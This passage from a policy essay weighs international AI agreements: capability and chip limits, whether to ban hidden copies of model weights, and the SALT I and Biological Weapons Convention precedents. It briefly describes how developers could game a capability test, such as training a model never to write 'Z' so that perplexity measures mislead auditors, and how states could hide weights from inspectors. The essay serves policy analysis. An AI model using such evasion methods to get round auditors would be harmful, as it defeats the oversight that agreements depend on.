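Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's worries, that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an overhang. A developer that broke the limit, or a rival that stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. In the terms of an exposure agreement, breakout time would shrink even while everyone kept the rules. Larsen and colleagues also point out that a developer could easily cheat. For example, a model trained never to write the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary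 text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because an imperfect standard would slow development and the parties could improve it.

A capability limit is attractive for an exposure agreement because it describes the model, not how its owner trained it. A limit on training operations goes out of date as methods improve, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise theirs whenever a model reached a given performance with less computing than before. A capability limit needs less such revision, but somebody has to test the model. Developers might let one another's auditors do this, but a government that had trained a model in secret would not. Neither company's proposal deals with governments.

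Timing is the larger problem. The two unreleased models have already found weaknesses in working cryptography, and a state would value a copy of either one. A limit on future models would come too late to prevent that use, but it could still prevent more dangerous copies, such as one that could run a recursion on few chips.

### For and against a clause that nobody can check

Parties that agree to limit chips and training would still have to decide whether to promise anything about the weights. One argument against such a promise is that it would restrain only states that meant to keep it, so an honest state would lose its reserve copy while a dishonest one kept its own. Since each side knows this, even a state that would prefer to comply has a reason to keep a copy in case its rival does.

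A promise would also create suspicions that no one could settle. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance its rival has hidden a copy. Its intelligence service would produce an alarming report 60 percent of the time if the copy existed and 20 percent of the time if it did not. After such a report, the chance that the rival is cheating rises to about 43 percent. Without one, it falls only to about 11 percent. If the government suspected a hidden missile silo, it could send inspectors and bring its estimate close to zero or 100 percent. With a suspected file, the estimate would stay near 43 percent, and under MAIM the government would have to decide whether that was enough to attack.

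To reduce the doubt, the parties would need access to the places where states keep their most valuable secrets. A thief could use a registry of storage sites to find the weights. An inspector who could fingerprint a file would have close access to it, and one dishonest inspector might help a rival more than years of hacking. The United States would have the most to lose, since its models are ahead.

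The main argument for a clause on weights is that a state that found a copy of its rival's model in a bunker would have evidence of a violation, and other countries would have a reason to take its side. Without the clause, the state could only complain about something legal. Finke expects great powers to comply with an AI agreement mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. Copying weights can't cause that damage if nothing forbids it.

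A rule on weights would also change the legal position of people who know about a hidden site. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, and Baker and colleagues think they would suit many kinds of rule. If the backup were lawful, an engineer who reported it would only be revealing a state secret. If the agreement banned the backup and required governments to protect anyone who reported a violation, the engineer would have a legal defense, though few would want to rely on it in a country without independent courts.

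A ban can also change how officials behave inside a government. To break it, they would have to hide the copying program from some of their own lawyers and colleagues, and a cautious minister might decide that it wasn't worth the trouble. This benefit is the hardest to measure. Arms control has well-known precedents both for leaving out what nobody could count and for banning it anyway.

### Missiles in storage

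The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with the ABM Treaty and a five-year interim agreement on offensive weapons. The interim agreement froze the number of fixed launchers for long-range land-based missiles at about 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and capped the launch tubes on submarines. It did not limit the missiles themselves. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite, but not the spare missiles in its warehouses. Both sides could accept this because a missile was of little use without a launcher, and reloading a silo was slow.

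This is the best precedent for limiting chips and leaving weights out. It also shows that negotiators can return to a gap later. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, would have banned them from storing extra missiles at launch sites or developing ways to reload quickly. Once Moscow had accepted inspectors, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered stored missiles as well.

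The interim agreement, however, did not limit warheads, so both countries fitted several to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning concerns the same kind of shift, from what an agreement limits to the closest alternative it leaves unlimited.

Chips have serious defects as a stand-in for launchers. Silos were large concrete structures with one purpose, and satellites had to watch a few thousand of them. AI chips number in the millions, and most do ordinary commercial work. A hidden silo would have hardly affected the balance, since it added one missile to a force of more than a thousand, but a model running on a hundred hidden chips could find a flaw that opens a rival's networks. Spare missiles were also expensive, which limited their number even without a rule, whereas a state can make as many copies of a model as it likes.

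### A ban without inspectors

Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a month before the SALT I talks ended, and it took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins in types and amounts that have no peaceful justification, along with the weapons to deliver them. It has no inspectors, but a country that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

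The Soviet Union, one of the convention's sponsors, violated it by expanding a secret program after signing. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for more than a decade no one could prove otherwise. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, provided the decisive evidence. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992.

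The Biological Weapons Convention is a strong example for opponents of a weights clause. It did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating, and it may have helped the Soviets by reassuring everyone else. But the convention became useful after Pasechnik defected. Britain and the United States could tell Moscow privately that it was breaking a treaty it had helped to write, and their experts were visiting Soviet laboratories by January 1991. No country now openly claims a right to biological weapons, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to the convention, since the United States had given up its own program in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature.

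That decision was fairly easy because American officials thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Nobody thinks this of the best AI models. The convention also bans something that few governments would defend in public, while the weights in a bunker may be the same ones used to answer schoolchildren's questions, so a rule could forbid keeping them in the bunker but not the weights themselves. And a germ program needs laboratories, production plants and a large staff, any of which can reveal it, while a stored file needs none of these. Even though the Soviet program had all of them, as well as a fatal accident, Moscow did not admit to it until 20 years after the convention opened for signature.

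The precedents favor an agreement that relies on chip limits and adds a promise about weights that could be broken without much damage. The negotiators would set the chip limits on the assumption that every party has kept a copy of everything it has trained. The promise could forbid only keeping a new model's weights at an undeclared site together with the chips to run them, much as SALT II would have kept spare missiles away from silos. Inspectors who found such a site could at least count the chips. The agreement would protect anyone who reported such a site, and send suspicions to a joint commission like the one that handled complaints under the ABM Treaty. It should also say that a suspected copy does not by itself justify sabotage.

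A small site looking for software flaws would probably escape all of this. Only stopping early enough would prevent that use, and it is probably too late to do that for the strongest models of late 2026.

| Design | What the parties must do | Main cost | How it fails | Who argues for it, or for something close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave weights out | Expose training sites and limit training | Low for companies that run models | Existing models may already be dangerous, and protected sites could start training | Hendrycks and Khoja; Scher and colleagues |
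| Limit chips | Declare chips, trace new ones and cap those outside declared sites | Inspections of many ordinary businesses | Smuggled chips and very small sites escape the count | Scher and Thiergart; Baker and colleagues; Al Ramiah and colleagues |
| Register models and restrict storage | List each model and keep its weights only at exposed sites | Slower service, and no lawful reserve copy | No one can rule out a secret backup | Harack and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
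| Lock weights or share an off-switch | Fit secure processors and renew licenses jointly | Any party could halt the others' civilian AI | Owners keep unlocked copies and older chips | Al Ramiah and colleagues; proposals that Finke describes |
| Stop before models are dangerous in use | Agree on a capability limit or a breakout time and halt there | The benefits of models that nobody builds | The limit comes too late, or developers get around the measure | The September 2026 breakout-time essay; OpenAI and Kaplan, for limits among companies |
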